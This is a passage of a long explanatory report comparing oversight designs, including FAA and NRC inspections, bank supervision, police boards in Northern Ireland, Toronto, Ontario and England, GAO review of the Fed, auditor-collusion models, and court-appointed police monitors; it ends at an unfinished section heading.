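On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, but nobody had recorded its removal, as required. Without that record, no one knew to inspect the work after workers closed the panel.

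An auditor checking paperwork would have had great difficulty finding this fault, because the key record did not exist and the other records were consistent without it. New York's police auditors have the same problem with stops that officers never write up. Physical checks of finished aircraft would not have been enough either, because the cabin's interior lining covers the panel. Someone needed to check the bolts during the hours when they were visible.

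That June the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told a Senate committee that his agency had been too hands-off with Boeing and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. He had already put more inspectors in the factories, and he said the change was permanent. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that the FAA's audits had also failed to make Boeing deal with repeated lapses in recording the removal of parts.

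This is the strongest case against relying on audits alone. An inspector on the factory floor would probably have missed those four bolts too, because Boeing was building dozens of these aircraft a month. But workers' habit of opening finished sections without the required record would have been visible on many more days than the fault, so the inspector could have noticed it and asked why.

### Ways to keep insiders alert

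Nuclear inspectors live near the plants they inspect, so the NRC tries to limit their ties to plant employees. It requires inspectors to disclose earlier relationships with employees and discourages them from attending social events with plant workers. The NRC (2022) also stated that no resident inspector could stay at one plant for more than seven years. Bank regulators move senior examiners between banks, and a US law bars many of these examiners from working for a bank within a year of leading its supervision.

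Rotation makes overseers less likely to befriend staff or grow used to how a plant runs, but with each move the plant loses an overseer who knows it well, and that knowledge was the reason for stationing someone there. To limit the loss, the NRC (2026) allows a departing resident about three months to hand over to a successor at the nuclear fuel facilities it oversees. During the handover, however, newcomers learn what is normal from the people whose habits the rotation was supposed to break. And if capture can set in within three weeks, a seven-year limit is far too long. Moving examiners from bank to bank would not have solved the problem at the New York Fed, where their own managers pressed them to be cautious.

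The NRC also posts inspectors in pairs, and adds a third at plants with three reactors. A second inspector can challenge a colleague's lenient judgement and makes private favours harder to hide. But two people who share an office and hear the same explanations each morning can both come to see a problem such as rust as normal.

Head-office review brings in people who don't work at the plant every day. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, issued in March 2025, managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and must assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Resident inspectors must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. These visits are probably the cheapest remedy for habituation, because they show inspectors what staff at a different plant consider acceptable.

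Under the same rules, managers are to ask the plant's executives what they think of the NRC's work and whether they have had serious conflicts with its inspectors. Managers need to hear about an inspector who bullies people or gets facts wrong. But an inspector who knows that the manager will ask the executives may hesitate to confront them, even when confrontation is justified. Enron got an awkward Arthur Andersen partner taken off its affairs by complaining about him. The NRC does tell managers to check whether complaints are valid, and it defines objectivity as being neither partial nor antagonistic.

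Review by superiors will not help if they are more lenient than the people on site, as Beim found in New York. Staff who disagree with their superiors then need a way to bypass them. At the NRC, staff who disagree with a proposal can file a formal "non-concurrence", which goes to the agency's commissioners with the proposal. Commissioner Bradley Crowell cited one in March 2026 when he opposed part of a plan to reduce inspections.

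Automatic consequences would address the failure at Silicon Valley Bank more directly. When an NRC inspector's finding is rated White or worse, the plant normally faces extra inspections under a published scheme, so officials do not have to agree each time on whether to respond. A bank regulator could likewise set a rule that a finding still open after a year becomes a formal order unless a named official explains in writing why it should not. Examiners might then write fewer findings, or rate them as less serious, to avoid triggering the rule.

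### Fewer visits from outside, 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce burdens on the nuclear industry, and Congress had already asked it in 2024 to make oversight more efficient. King's staff responded with the largest cut to reactor inspections since the present system began in 2000. The table gives their figures for a typical site, in hours of inspection a year:

| Area | Before | Proposed |
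|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff argued that plants had become safer. Events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told colleagues that several kinds of inspection produced few findings because operators ran those programmes well. He may be right, but operators may run them well because they expect inspections.

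The plan keeps both resident inspectors at each site and mostly cuts the work of visiting specialists. The staff wanted to end routine inspections by the team that examines how plants correct their own faults, because none of the twelve White findings had come from them. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* replied that this misunderstood the team's purpose. Crowell wanted inspectors "not assigned to that site" to judge objectively whether the operator was finding and fixing problems.

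The commissioners approved the cuts on March 25, 2026, but kept a smaller version of the team, with two members instead of four and a visit every three years. They cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace an average of 280 hours of inspection a year with one 175-hour inspection annually. The commission's decision, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), schedules that inspection only every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. Crowell had called an annual engineering visit essential.

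The NRC has therefore kept the inspectors who know each plant best and reduced visits from the inspectors least likely to have grown used to it. The staff listed the chance of missing hidden faults among the plan's drawbacks. They also recommended fewer hours for checking boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

Under a separate change, inspectors will stop including many small problems in their public reports. Under the new threshold, a problem that might make equipment less reliable in future will generally count as minor unless it has already had an effect. The operator must still correct it, but often the only record will be in the operator's own files. NRC rules already forbid inspectors to track minor issues over time. Each rule has a reasonable purpose. Inspectors in different regions had disagreed about what was worth reporting, and Crowell supported the new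 threshold. But together the rules make it easier to overlook a series of small signs like those at Davis-Besse.

The plants will also take over the mock attacks that test their guards. By 2028, the NRC will observe these exercises instead of leading them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Crowell told senators at a budget hearing that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House has proposed cutting the budget of the NRC's inspector general by 24%.

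Bank supervision has moved in a similar direction. In October 2025 the Fed's new vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told staff that her division in Washington would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. Under new principles, examiners are to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and documents. Two other federal regulators proposed similar limits on formal findings. Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates was a material financial risk, so examiners could still have pursued it under such principles, and might have done so sooner with fewer minor findings to write up. But weak procedures are often the first sign of a financial problem, and the bank's supervisors were already waiting too long for proof.

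The FAA has restored some of Boeing's authority while keeping inspectors in its factories. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Since September 2025, Boeing's employees have again issued some of them, in alternate weeks. The FAA said that this would free its own inspectors to watch production, which is a reasonable exchange if the inspectors do so. Earlier that month, it had proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who approved aircraft on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague had judged that it did not meet the standards.

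The NRC plans to assess its changes by December 2028, and a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on September 18 asks whether the agency has considered their combined effect on safety. That effect will be hard to judge early because White findings are rare. There were twelve in ten years, or about one a year, so two years of the new system would produce two or three if nothing had changed, and a fall to one would prove very little.

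## Police boards and operational independence

A police board governs the organisation it oversees, unlike bank examiners and resident inspectors, who only watch. In Ontario, a board of people unconnected with the police consults the chief, sets the force's objectives and priorities, and makes policies that the chief must follow (Morden, 2012, *Independent Civilian Review into Matters Relating to the G20 Summit*).

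After Northern Ireland's peace agreement of 1998, an independent commission led by the British politician Chris Patten proposed an especially full design for such a board, as a new way to govern a police force that much of the Catholic population distrusted. In *Accountability II*, Patten's commission (1999) recommended a Policing Board that would set three-to-five-year objectives and adopt an annual plan drafted by the chief constable. The board would negotiate the police budget with the government, allocate the money and monitor how the force spent it. It would appoint the chief constable and, if the government agreed, could call on one who performed poorly to retire. It would meet in public once a month to hear the chief constable's report.

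### Why boards may not direct operations

When Toronto hosted the G20 summit in 2010, Ontario law barred police boards from directing the police chief on "specific operational decisions" or the daily running of the force. Without such a rule, a board could order the chief to drop a fraud investigation into a member's business partner, or to open a case against a political opponent.

Before 1969, people in Northern Ireland saw the police as taking direction from the Minister of Home Affairs. Patten's commission did not want any minister to "even appear to have the power to direct the police". It also accepted that often only the police chief has all the facts and expertise an operational decision requires.

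It is harder to say which decisions are operational. A board can decide that officers should carry out fewer strip searches, but it cannot tell them whether to search a particular suspect. Deciding how many officers to send to a large protest falls between the two. Patten's commission consulted police and their overseers in several countries, who mostly advised that it was "difficult if not impossible" to define the full scope of an officer's duties. The commission could not find the term "operational independence" in any legislation.

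If nobody has defined the limits of operational independence, a police chief can expand them. The body then overseeing Northern Ireland's police told the commission that it had no way to pursue a matter once a chief constable declared it operational.

### Patten's "operational responsibility"

The commission concluded that the term "operational independence" was a large part of the problem, and proposed "operational responsibility" instead. Under this principle, the chief constable has the right and the duty to take operational decisions, and neither the board nor the government may dictate them. But the chief must explain those decisions afterwards, and none is exempt from inquiry.

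Patten's commission recommended that the police board be able to demand a report on anything the police did, including the reasons for an operational decision. The chief could object only on narrow grounds, such as national security, sensitive personnel matters or cases before the courts, and a government minister would settle the dispute. If the report was unsatisfactory, the board could open an inquiry, using its own staff or asking the Police Ombudsman, the police inspectorate or the public auditors to help. Every officer would have to cooperate. Without these powers, the board could respond to an obstructive chief only by calling for the chief's retirement. Boards will rarely do something so drastic, so a chief could safely ignore many smaller requests.

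A police chief can be free to act and still be audited, because the audit comes afterwards. Suppose the chief sends riot police into a crowd on Saturday. Nobody on the board can cancel the order that day. On Monday the board asks for the chief's reasons, and over the following months auditors check those reasons against radio logs and video.

The audit is partly meant to make the chief think about those auditors on Saturday. A chief who expects them to ask whether the decision was reasonable, given what the police knew, has a motive to decide carefully and keep good records. If they blame the chief for every bad outcome, the chief may become too cautious, like the Chilean purchasing officers who avoided auctions because auditors found more faults with auctions.

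A decision is harder to separate from its audit when it takes months. If board members ask, halfway through an investigation, why detectives have not yet charged a well-known politician, the chief may take the question as an instruction. The commission's list of exceptions mentions cases before the courts but not investigations that have not reached court. A board could postpone its questions until the investigation ends, or let someone without political interests ask them.

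The commission's ideas became law only in part. Hillyard and Tomlinson (2000), in *Patterns of Policing and Policing Patten*, argued that the government's bill of May 2000 rejected the core of them, although the new Policing Board got powers to call for reports and start inquiries. The commission had wanted ten of the board's 19 members to come from Northern Ireland's elected Assembly, so that neither ministers nor the police could easily disregard the board. FairPlanet's *The police reform in Northern Ireland* reports that repeated collapses of the power-sharing government made it difficult to appoint members, and that the board went almost two years without a human rights adviser.

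### The questions Toronto's board did not ask

World leaders met in Toronto on June 26 and 27, 2010. Vandals damaged property, and police arrested more than 1,100 people, according to iNFOnews' *Police oversight body was in the dark before violence-marred G20 summit*. John Morden, a retired judge, then examined what the city's police board had done.

He found that the board had misread the law. It treated the ban on directing operations as a ban on asking about them, although the law put no limit on the information a board could seek. In March 2010 the chair emailed the chief to request reports on finances, community and media relations, and staffing, adding that the board did not want information about confidential operational matters. The police then wrote a 26-chapter plan for the summit, which the board never saw. When one member asked what safeguards would apply to a device that projects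 very loud sound at crowds, the chair criticised the member for raising it.

The police had agreed to guard a fence around the summit's high-security area. On the Saturday they kept so many officers near it that they lost control of the rest of the city centre. More than 12 hours passed before the federal police, who led the security operation, took over the fence and freed those officers to work elsewhere. Morden believed that a properly informed board would have told the chief to give the city priority.

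Nobody can test that belief, and the board might have changed little. The police had four months to prepare plans that would normally take up to two years, and the federal police could override them. But the board's role was to ask questions such as who would protect the rest of the city while officers guarded a fence, and asking them takes no tactical expertise.

Some board members blamed the chief for being secretive. Morden held the board responsible for its own ignorance. He also faulted it for sharing a lawyer with the police and for having some policies that merely required the chief to write a procedure, which the board did not normally see.

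One of Morden's 38 recommendations was that the chief brief the board before any "critical point", meaning an operation, event or issue that needs planning and approval by the force's top commanders. The board would help define what the police should achieve, and the police would decide how to achieve it. The board would also read the operational plan and could suggest changes, but the chief could reject them. The Ottawa Police Services Board (2013) later considered a proposal to draft its own policy on the issues Morden had raised.

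The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Toronto's board before the summit | Patten's commission | Morden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an operation | Asks nothing about operations | Sets objectives for three to five years and adopts the chief's annual plan | Also sets aims for the operation and comments on the plan |
| During it | Gives no orders | Gives no orders | Gives no orders |
| Afterwards | Has too little information to judge | Demands reasons and can open an inquiry | Reviews with the chief what happened and why |

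Morden's approach could prevent harm, such as a wrongful arrest, that Patten's would only uncover later. Neither man measured whether forces with stronger boards treat people better, so the case for both designs rests on reasoning and a few failures.

### When a board has to judge its own plan

A board that helps to shape an operation will later have to judge decisions it took part in, which is self-review. Suppose a board reads a plan to surround crowds at a summit and raises no objection, and officers then hold several hundred bystanders in the rain for hours. The board can still check fairly whether officers followed the plan. But it is badly placed to judge whether the plan was sound, because criticising the plan would mean criticising its own members. Even members who are honest are likely to keep thinking the plan was reasonable if they thought so before the summit.

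A board that is more involved beforehand has more to defend later. If its members voted for the plan, they cannot say that the chief chose it, as they could if they had only received it. Morden limited this problem by giving the board a right to comment on the plan instead of a right to approve it, though a board that stayed silent about a bad plan would still have a reason to hide that it had not objected.

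Patten's commission proposed that a senior judicial figure oversee the most secret police work, such as surveillance, the use of informants and undercover operations. This commissioner could demand documents and begin inspections without waiting for a complaint, but would not authorise operations. The drawback is that the overseer may discover an unlawful operation only after it has done harm. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether evaluators inside AI companies should be able to approve or halt work.

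Another remedy is to bring in an outsider. The Toronto Police Services Board called for an independent review in July 2010 and launched it that September, according to the Independent Civilian Review into Matters Relating to the G20 Summit's *G20 Review Final Report* (2012). The board was therefore commissioning a review of its own conduct, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own pollution auditors. Morden, the retired judge who led the review, still criticised the board severely. A retired judge has a reputation to protect and, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, does not depend on the client for future work. It would still be safer for someone other than the board to choose the reviewer. Los Angeles has a more permanent arrangement, in which an inspector general works for the city's police commission.

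### US monetary policy and the bar on audit

Toronto's board wrongly believed that the law barred scrutiny, but US law does bar some scrutiny of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can examine much of the Fed's work, including how it supervises banks. But since 1978 the law has forbidden the GAO to audit the Fed's deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, chiefly its control of interest rates. An outside accounting firm audits the Fed's financial statements every year, so the argument is about who may review its policy judgements.

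Defenders of the exemption argue that politicians are tempted to push for lower interest rates, which can bring growth before an election and inflation after it. The GAO often investigates at the request of members of Congress, so legislators angry about a rate rise could request a review within weeks. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year to decide much the same question, so a review of its March decision would put pressure on its members in April. They might also speak less frankly to each other. Patten's separation of decision from audit works less well when the next decision is always close.

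Critics reply that unelected officials make choices that affect everyone's job and savings. The GAO can only report and recommend, so the Fed would remain free to set rates. The Fed already publishes minutes of its meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years, without losing its independence. The House of Representatives passed bills to remove the exemption in 2012 and 2014. In January 2016 the Senate voted 53 to 44 in favour of a similar bill, short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed.

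In 2010 Congress tried a compromise, ordering a single audit of the Fed's emergency lending during the financial crisis and giving the GAO continuing authority to check how the Fed administers certain loans and market transactions. The GAO reported in 2011 that the regional reserve banks had awarded most of their largest contracts for this work without competition, mainly because the work was urgent, and it recommended stronger rules on conflicts of interest. The GAO could reach these findings without deciding whether the Fed had been right to lend.

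The case for exempting monetary decisions from GAO review is strong when a decision is a month old but much weaker after ten years. Congress could let the GAO review these decisions once the meeting transcripts are public. Some of the officials would have left by then, so the audit would do little to deter them, but their successors could learn from it. A police chief who faces the same protesters every weekend has a similar claim to some delay before a full audit, but not to a permanent exemption.

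### Ontario's inspector of boards and forces

In April 2024 Ontario brought in a new policing law, which created an Inspector General of Policing to oversee boards as well as forces. The first Inspector General, Ryan Teschner, had been counsel to Morden's review. His inspectors don't have to wait for a complaint before checking whether a board or chief is meeting the province's standards. He also receives complaints about board members and inadequate policing, while a separate agency handles complaints about individual officers.

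A board that neglects to ask questions now has an outside auditor, which Toronto's board lacked in 2010. The inspector general can also order a board or chief to comply with the law, and can take stronger measures if they refuse. These powers bring back some self-review, since he may later have to judge whether his own orders worked. The risk is smaller than for a board that approved an operation, because he orders corrections and does not plan police work. He is less well protected from politics, because the provincial cabinet appoints him and the province writes the standards he enforces.

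### The end of police and crime commissioners

Since 2012, an elected police and crime commissioner has held the powers of a police board in most of England and Wales. The commissioner appoints and can dismiss the chief constable, sets the budget and writes the local policing plan. Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform Debate* (2025) records that ministers told Parliament on November 13, 2025 that they would abolish the post when current terms end in 2028. The Home Office called the system a "failed experiment" and said two in five people did not know commissioners existed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police and crime commissioners to be scrapped in England and Wales*.

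The UK Government set out its replacement for police and crime commissioners in a white paper in January 2026. Mayors will take over the role where possible. Elsewhere, council leaders and co-opted specialists will sit on Policing and Crime Boards, and each board will appoint someone to oversee the force day to day. In *Abolishing police and crime commissioners now is putting the cart before the horse*, an Institute for Government article, Rowland argues that the benefits of these boards are far from clear and that ministers should have settled their wider police reforms first.

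The plan also abolishes the panels that scrutinise commissioners. Existing scrutiny committees in each board member's own council will take over the panels' work. Councillors will then scrutinise the policing decisions of their own council's leader, and some of them may owe the leader their positions.

The plan would strengthen independent audit of the police. The national inspectorate examines every force, but forces can ignore its recommendations. With the agreement of the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, the chief inspector would be able to issue directions to a force that had failed to deal with a significant risk to public safety. A mayor or board would also have to consult the chief inspector before suspending a chief constable, and give written grounds.

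The Home Secretary would gain more power too. In 2011 ministers lost the power to force out a failing chief constable, and they now want a similar one. They also plan to make forces comply with a single set of national priorities. The UK Government promises that no elected official will direct chief constables on "whether or how to conduct an operation". *Policing White Paper*, a response by the law reform charity JUSTICE, calls for robust safeguards on these powers. It quotes Peter Fahy, a former chief constable, who fears that a future government might put a political appointee in charge of the planned national police service and tell it to concentrate on a particular racial group. A minister who can dismiss a chief for poor performance can influence operations without giving an order, because the chief can guess what the minister wants.

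These changes are not yet law. LBC's *Police forces in England and Wales to be restructured into local commands* reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, expects to put a Police Reform Bill before Parliament in spring 2027. Wales has no regional mayors, and Nation.Cymru's *Future of Wales's four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* reports that its arrangements are still under discussion. The commissioners' representatives continued to argue their case on December 1, 2026, telling a committee of MPs that communities need someone local they can hold to account, according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *Public confidence is central to national police reform*.

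Mahmood most recently proposed about 200 local commands, each with a named commander who answers to the community and to elected officials, according to the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026). This would bring the police closer to the people they serve. It would also require these commanders, most of them junior to a chief constable, to distinguish a politician's legitimate priority from an improper instruction about a case.

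## Combining inside oversight with outside audits

Overseers inside an organisation see a great deal, but capture, habit or their own part in a decision can keep them quiet. Outside auditors are freer to speak but see much less. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) used a mathematical model to work out how an employer should combine the two.

The shareholders in the model cannot tell whether a company did badly because conditions were hard or because its manager was idle. An internal auditor costs them nothing extra but may take a bribe to cover for the manager. An external auditor is honest but expensive. The best contract may be to keep the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

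Raising the manager's penalty is a poor substitute for an outside auditor. A manager who would lose $10,000 if exposed will pay an insider up to $10,000 to stay silent. If the penalty rises to $50,000, so does the largest bribe the manager would pay. A heavier penalty can therefore make detection less likely when insiders are corruptible. The deterrence condition leaves out this effect because it multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection as if the two were independent.

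### When to send the outsider, and how often

An outside auditor is worth the fee when insiders are easy to persuade to collude and the wrongdoing they would hide is costly. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, no matter how severe the penalties for fraud. Where most insiders are honest, an employer may do better to tolerate occasional collusion than to pay to prevent it, a result that Bac and Bag (2005), in *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control*, attribute to later work by Kofman and Lawarree. Bac and Bag add that a supervisor who hopes to sell silence has a reason to look hard for corruption, and that officials who expect to pay for that silence may take fewer bribes. This might suit an employer who cares only about costs, but it would ruin public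 trust in the supervisor.

Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped the assumption that the outsider is honest and considered two inspectors who might both take bribes. If the first expects the second to tell the truth, the first has reason to stay honest when:

B < γP

Here B is the bribe, γ is the chance that a second inspector follows, and P is the punishment for a false report. An inspector who is offered $1,000 and would lose a career worth $20,000 if caught will stay honest if the chance of a second check is above 5%. If the second inspector would find only 30% of what the first hid, that chance must be above about 17%. Capture seldom involves cash, so for most insiders B is an easier working life, which is hard to quantify.

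This arrangement can fail if each inspector expects the other to take a bribe. Suppose a manager gains $100 by hiding the truth, a second inspector follows up half of all clean reports, and an inspector who exposes the other's lie earns $90. Inspectors don't know whether they are first or second. Only the second can earn the reward, and an inspector who is offered a bribe has a one-in-three chance of being second, so refusing earns $30 on average. The manager can afford to pay each inspector up to about $67, so both will be offered enough to accept at $50. Even an enormous punishment for lying won't stop them, because neither expects the other to expose the lie.

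The employer can solve this by sometimes telling the second inspector that another has already visited. An inspector who knows this also knows that the first one lied, and will prefer the $90 reward to a $50 bribe. If the employer does this half the time and the punishment is worth $250, the first inspector will want at least $68 to take the risk, but the manager, who might now lose everything after paying the bribe, can afford only $60. Few inspectors reason so precisely, but the practical advice is that some outside auditors should arrive knowing what the insider reported. The scheme works only if the inspectors cannot talk to each other, and it is weaker if they meet repeatedly, so the second should come from somewhere else.

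An employer also has to keep sending the outsider after the threat of a visit has made everyone honest, when the visits find nothing and look like a waste of money. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar case when they proposed ending routine inspections by a team that had made no serious findings in ten years. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that the problem is worse with random audits, because people outside the organisation can hardly tell whether the employer is still carrying them out. One safeguard would be to draw the lots in public and publish the list of visits afterwards.

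### A captured insider and an occasional visitor

Suppose an inspector stationed inside a company notices 80% of its wrongs but, once captured, reports only a quarter of those. The regulator learns of 20%. It also sends an outside auditor, who comes half the time and detects 30% of wrongs on each visit, or 15% on average. If the two are independent, so that the auditor is as likely to find a wrong the insider left out as any other, the regulator learns of:

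1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.32

The same calculation gives the other results in the table:

| Arrangement | Wrongs the regulator learns of |
|---|---|
| Captured insider alone | 20% |
| Captured insider, with an auditor half the time | 32% |
| Captured insider, with an auditor every time | 44% |
| Honest insider, with an auditor half the time | 83% |

The auditor's own discoveries add 12 percentage points. If fear of the auditor makes the insider report everything, the total rises by another 51 points, far more than the regulator could gain by doubling the number of visits.

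The gain from discoveries can also be smaller than 12 points. An auditor who works from the insider's files may find only what the insider has already reported, which would leave the total at 20%. To find more, auditors need their own sources, such as a physical inspection or interviews with staff.

Fear of the auditor makes an insider honest only if the risk of exposure is high enough. An insider who hides one wrong has a 15% chance of being exposed. If the insider hides ten before a possible visit, the chance that the auditor comes and finds at least one is about 49%. But finding a wrong doesn't prove that the insider knew about it. Davis-Besse was unusual because investigators knew a resident inspector had seen a photograph of the rust. If inspectors have to log everything they notice, including problems that seem too minor to report, they can't as easily claim later that they saw nothing.

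New York's reviews of police stops partly test whether outside checks make insiders more accurate. The findings of the police department's own auditors moved close to the court monitor's, while sergeants kept approving nearly every stop. The difference may be due as much to the help the monitor's team gave the auditors as to any fear of her, and the sergeants had little to fear from their commanders.

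### Los Angeles: a board with its own auditor

In Los Angeles, the mayor appoints five civilians to the Board of Police Commissioners, which sets police policy and rules on whether shootings complied with it. The chief decides on discipline. The board has an inspector general, whose office takes complaints and audits the force. An agenda of the Los Angeles Police Commission (2025) lists a report from the chief followed by one from the inspector general, so commissioners can hear both accounts of the force at one meeting.

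One audit examined stops by the police gang unit in 2023. According to LAist, the inspector general, Matthew Barragan, found that officers did not consistently follow the rules for consent searches, for switching on cameras and for photographing people they had detained. Many of the people they stopped would not have known these rules well enough to complain. The findings went to a board that can rewrite the rules itself, whereas most auditors can only recommend changes.

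The board's knowledge still depends on what its auditor has time to examine. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Annual Audit Plan Calendar Year 2025* listed January 2022 as the date of the last report on less serious uses of force, and listed no earlier report on vehicle pursuits. In 2022, the board ordered a review of how the department trains new officers in the field, and the inspector general's office published it in October 2024.

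The inspector general is independent of the chief but not of the board. The board can change the audit plan, and a July 2026 cover letter to the *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) asked commissioners to "review and approve" the findings. This matters little when an audit concerns officers who ignored a rule, but more when the rule itself is bad. The board wrote the rule, so the problem of self-review extends to an audit of it by the board's employee.

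The arrangement failed early on. The first inspector general resigned in 1998 after disputes with the board over her authority. In 1999 prosecutors learned from an officer in an anti-gang unit in the Rampart area that members of the unit had beaten and framed suspects. The officer had been caught stealing cocaine and wanted a lighter sentence. The city then strengthened the inspector general's powers and accepted a court-appointed monitor. Nobody has measured how much the combination of board and auditor changes officers' behaviour without that monitor.

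### Judges, inspectors and a tribunal over British intelligence

The United Kingdom oversees secret surveillance at three points. Before a warrant takes effect, a minister must sign it and a judge must approve it. Inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, later visit the agencies to check how they used their powers. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can hear secret evidence. This system began replacing an older one in 2017.

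A case at MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, tested all three forms of monitoring. The law lets MI5 collect data in bulk, including data on people not suspected of anything, provided it limits how long it keeps the data, reviews what it holds and deletes what it no longer needs. MI5 was not meeting these conditions in parts of its computer system. The people affected could not complain because they did not know MI5 had their data.

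Each channel had a different view of the problem:

| Channel | Before MI5's disclosure in 2019 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' approval of warrants | Relied on MI5's assurances that it handled data lawfully | Could make MI5's next warrants depend on repairs |
| Inspections | Had not uncovered the breaches | Examined the systems and confirmed serious breaches within weeks |
| Tribunal | Ruled on MI5's bulk data in 2016 and 2018 without knowing of the breaches | Established how long they had lasted and who should have acted |

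MI5 took the first step itself in February 2019, when it told the commissioner's office about the problem, which some MI5 staff had known about for years. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023), MI5 later conceded that it had broken the rules between 2016 and 2019 and should have reported this to the commissioner.

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International brought a case in January 2020, after the commissioner's findings had become public. Three years later the tribunal found "serious failings in compliance" from late 2014 to April 2019, as Reuters (2023) reported. It also found that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for MI5, had not made adequate enquiries while approving warrants from 2016 onwards. New Law Journal's *Spies under fire for secret surveillance* (2023) reports that successive home secretaries had ignored signs of the breaches and kept approving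 warrants. The judges' approval was supposed to guard against careless ministers, but judges and ministers relied on the same assurances from MI5. A second check adds much less when it depends on the same source as the first.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had the same weakness in its earlier cases. It found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour, which is the duty to tell a court relevant facts, even those that hurt its own case. Privacy International therefore applied to reopen the claim that the tribunal had decided in 2016 and 2018.

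The combination worked better once the facts had been disclosed. Inspectors could examine computers that no complainant would see. Judges in the same office controlled the warrants that MI5 needed, which gave MI5 a strong reason to fix the problems quickly. The complaint then produced a public account of the ministry's failings, which an inspection of MI5 might not have covered. But the breaches had lasted more than four years by then, and the case offers no evidence that three channels detect a well-hidden problem sooner than one. At most, the prospect of inspection may have encouraged MI5 to admit the breaches.

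The commissioner's office also combines approving warrants with inspecting their use. That gives its findings force but brings back self-review, since an inspector may have to report that a colleague approved a warrant on false assurances. Patten's commission avoided this in its plan for Northern Ireland by not letting its commissioner for covert policing authorise operations.

### Monitors with a judge behind them

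American courts have had outsiders oversee police departments for years at a time. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue a police force over a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. Many cases end in a consent decree, and the court often appoints a monitor, whom the city pays. The Policing Project (2024), a centre at New York University, describes the monitor as an independent judge of compliance and a technical adviser to the police. New York's monitor has a similar role, although her post came out of a private lawsuit.

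Monitors therefore know much of what an insider knows and report to a judge who can order the department to act. Their advisory work makes them more useful but adds a risk that they will end up reviewing their own advice.

Goh (2020) studied killings by police in more than 900 departments between 2000 and 2016, 36 of which had been subject to some federal intervention. Killings fell by 29% where a court had appointed a monitor to oversee a decree. Decrees without a monitor brought no significant change. Where the Justice Department only sent a letter recommending reforms, killings rose by 85%. Goh suggests that police may have taken the letter as a sign that they could carry on as before.

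This comparison comes closest to testing what a monitor adds, because a decree binds a department with or without one, but it is still a weak test. Judges did not assign monitors at random, and the departments that got them may also have had larger budgets for reform. With only 36 departments split among several kinds of intervention, a few unusual cities could produce a large percentage change. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant change in another also do not establish that the two groups differ. Since investigations usually follow a notorious incident, killings might have fallen anyway.

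Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) found modestly fewer civil rights lawsuits against police departments after a consent decree. This could reflect better policing, but the study compared departments before and after a whole package of reforms, so its results don't show what the monitor contributed.

The results on crime depend on how the intervention began. Devi and Fryer (2020) found that federal investigations were usually followed by slightly less crime. But in five cities where a death or beating had caused national outrage just before the investigation, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Officers in some of these cities had sharply reduced their contact with the public. In Chicago, one of the five, the Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found no appreciable effect of the later decree on police conduct, and some evidence that the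 process leading up to it had made crime worse. The institute, a conservative think tank, called its evidence preliminary. Both findings suggest that the harm came from the crisis and the investigation, before any monitor started work.

Los Angeles had the opposite experience. Its decree took effect in 2001, and a Harvard team found that by 2009 officers were making more stops and arrests, crime had fallen, and 83% of residents thought the police were doing a good or excellent job. For most of that time the city had a civilian board, an inspector general and a court monitor at once. It also had a new chief who favoured the reforms, and crime was falling across the country. The decree probably helped, but not all the gains can be credited to it, let alone to the monitor.

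Researchers have not established how well police reform settlements work. The criminologist Samuel Walker counted settlements with forty agencies, twenty of them under court-enforced decrees, and found no comprehensive study of the programme. Evaluations of individual departments were generally favourable, though some later slid back.

### What monitors cost

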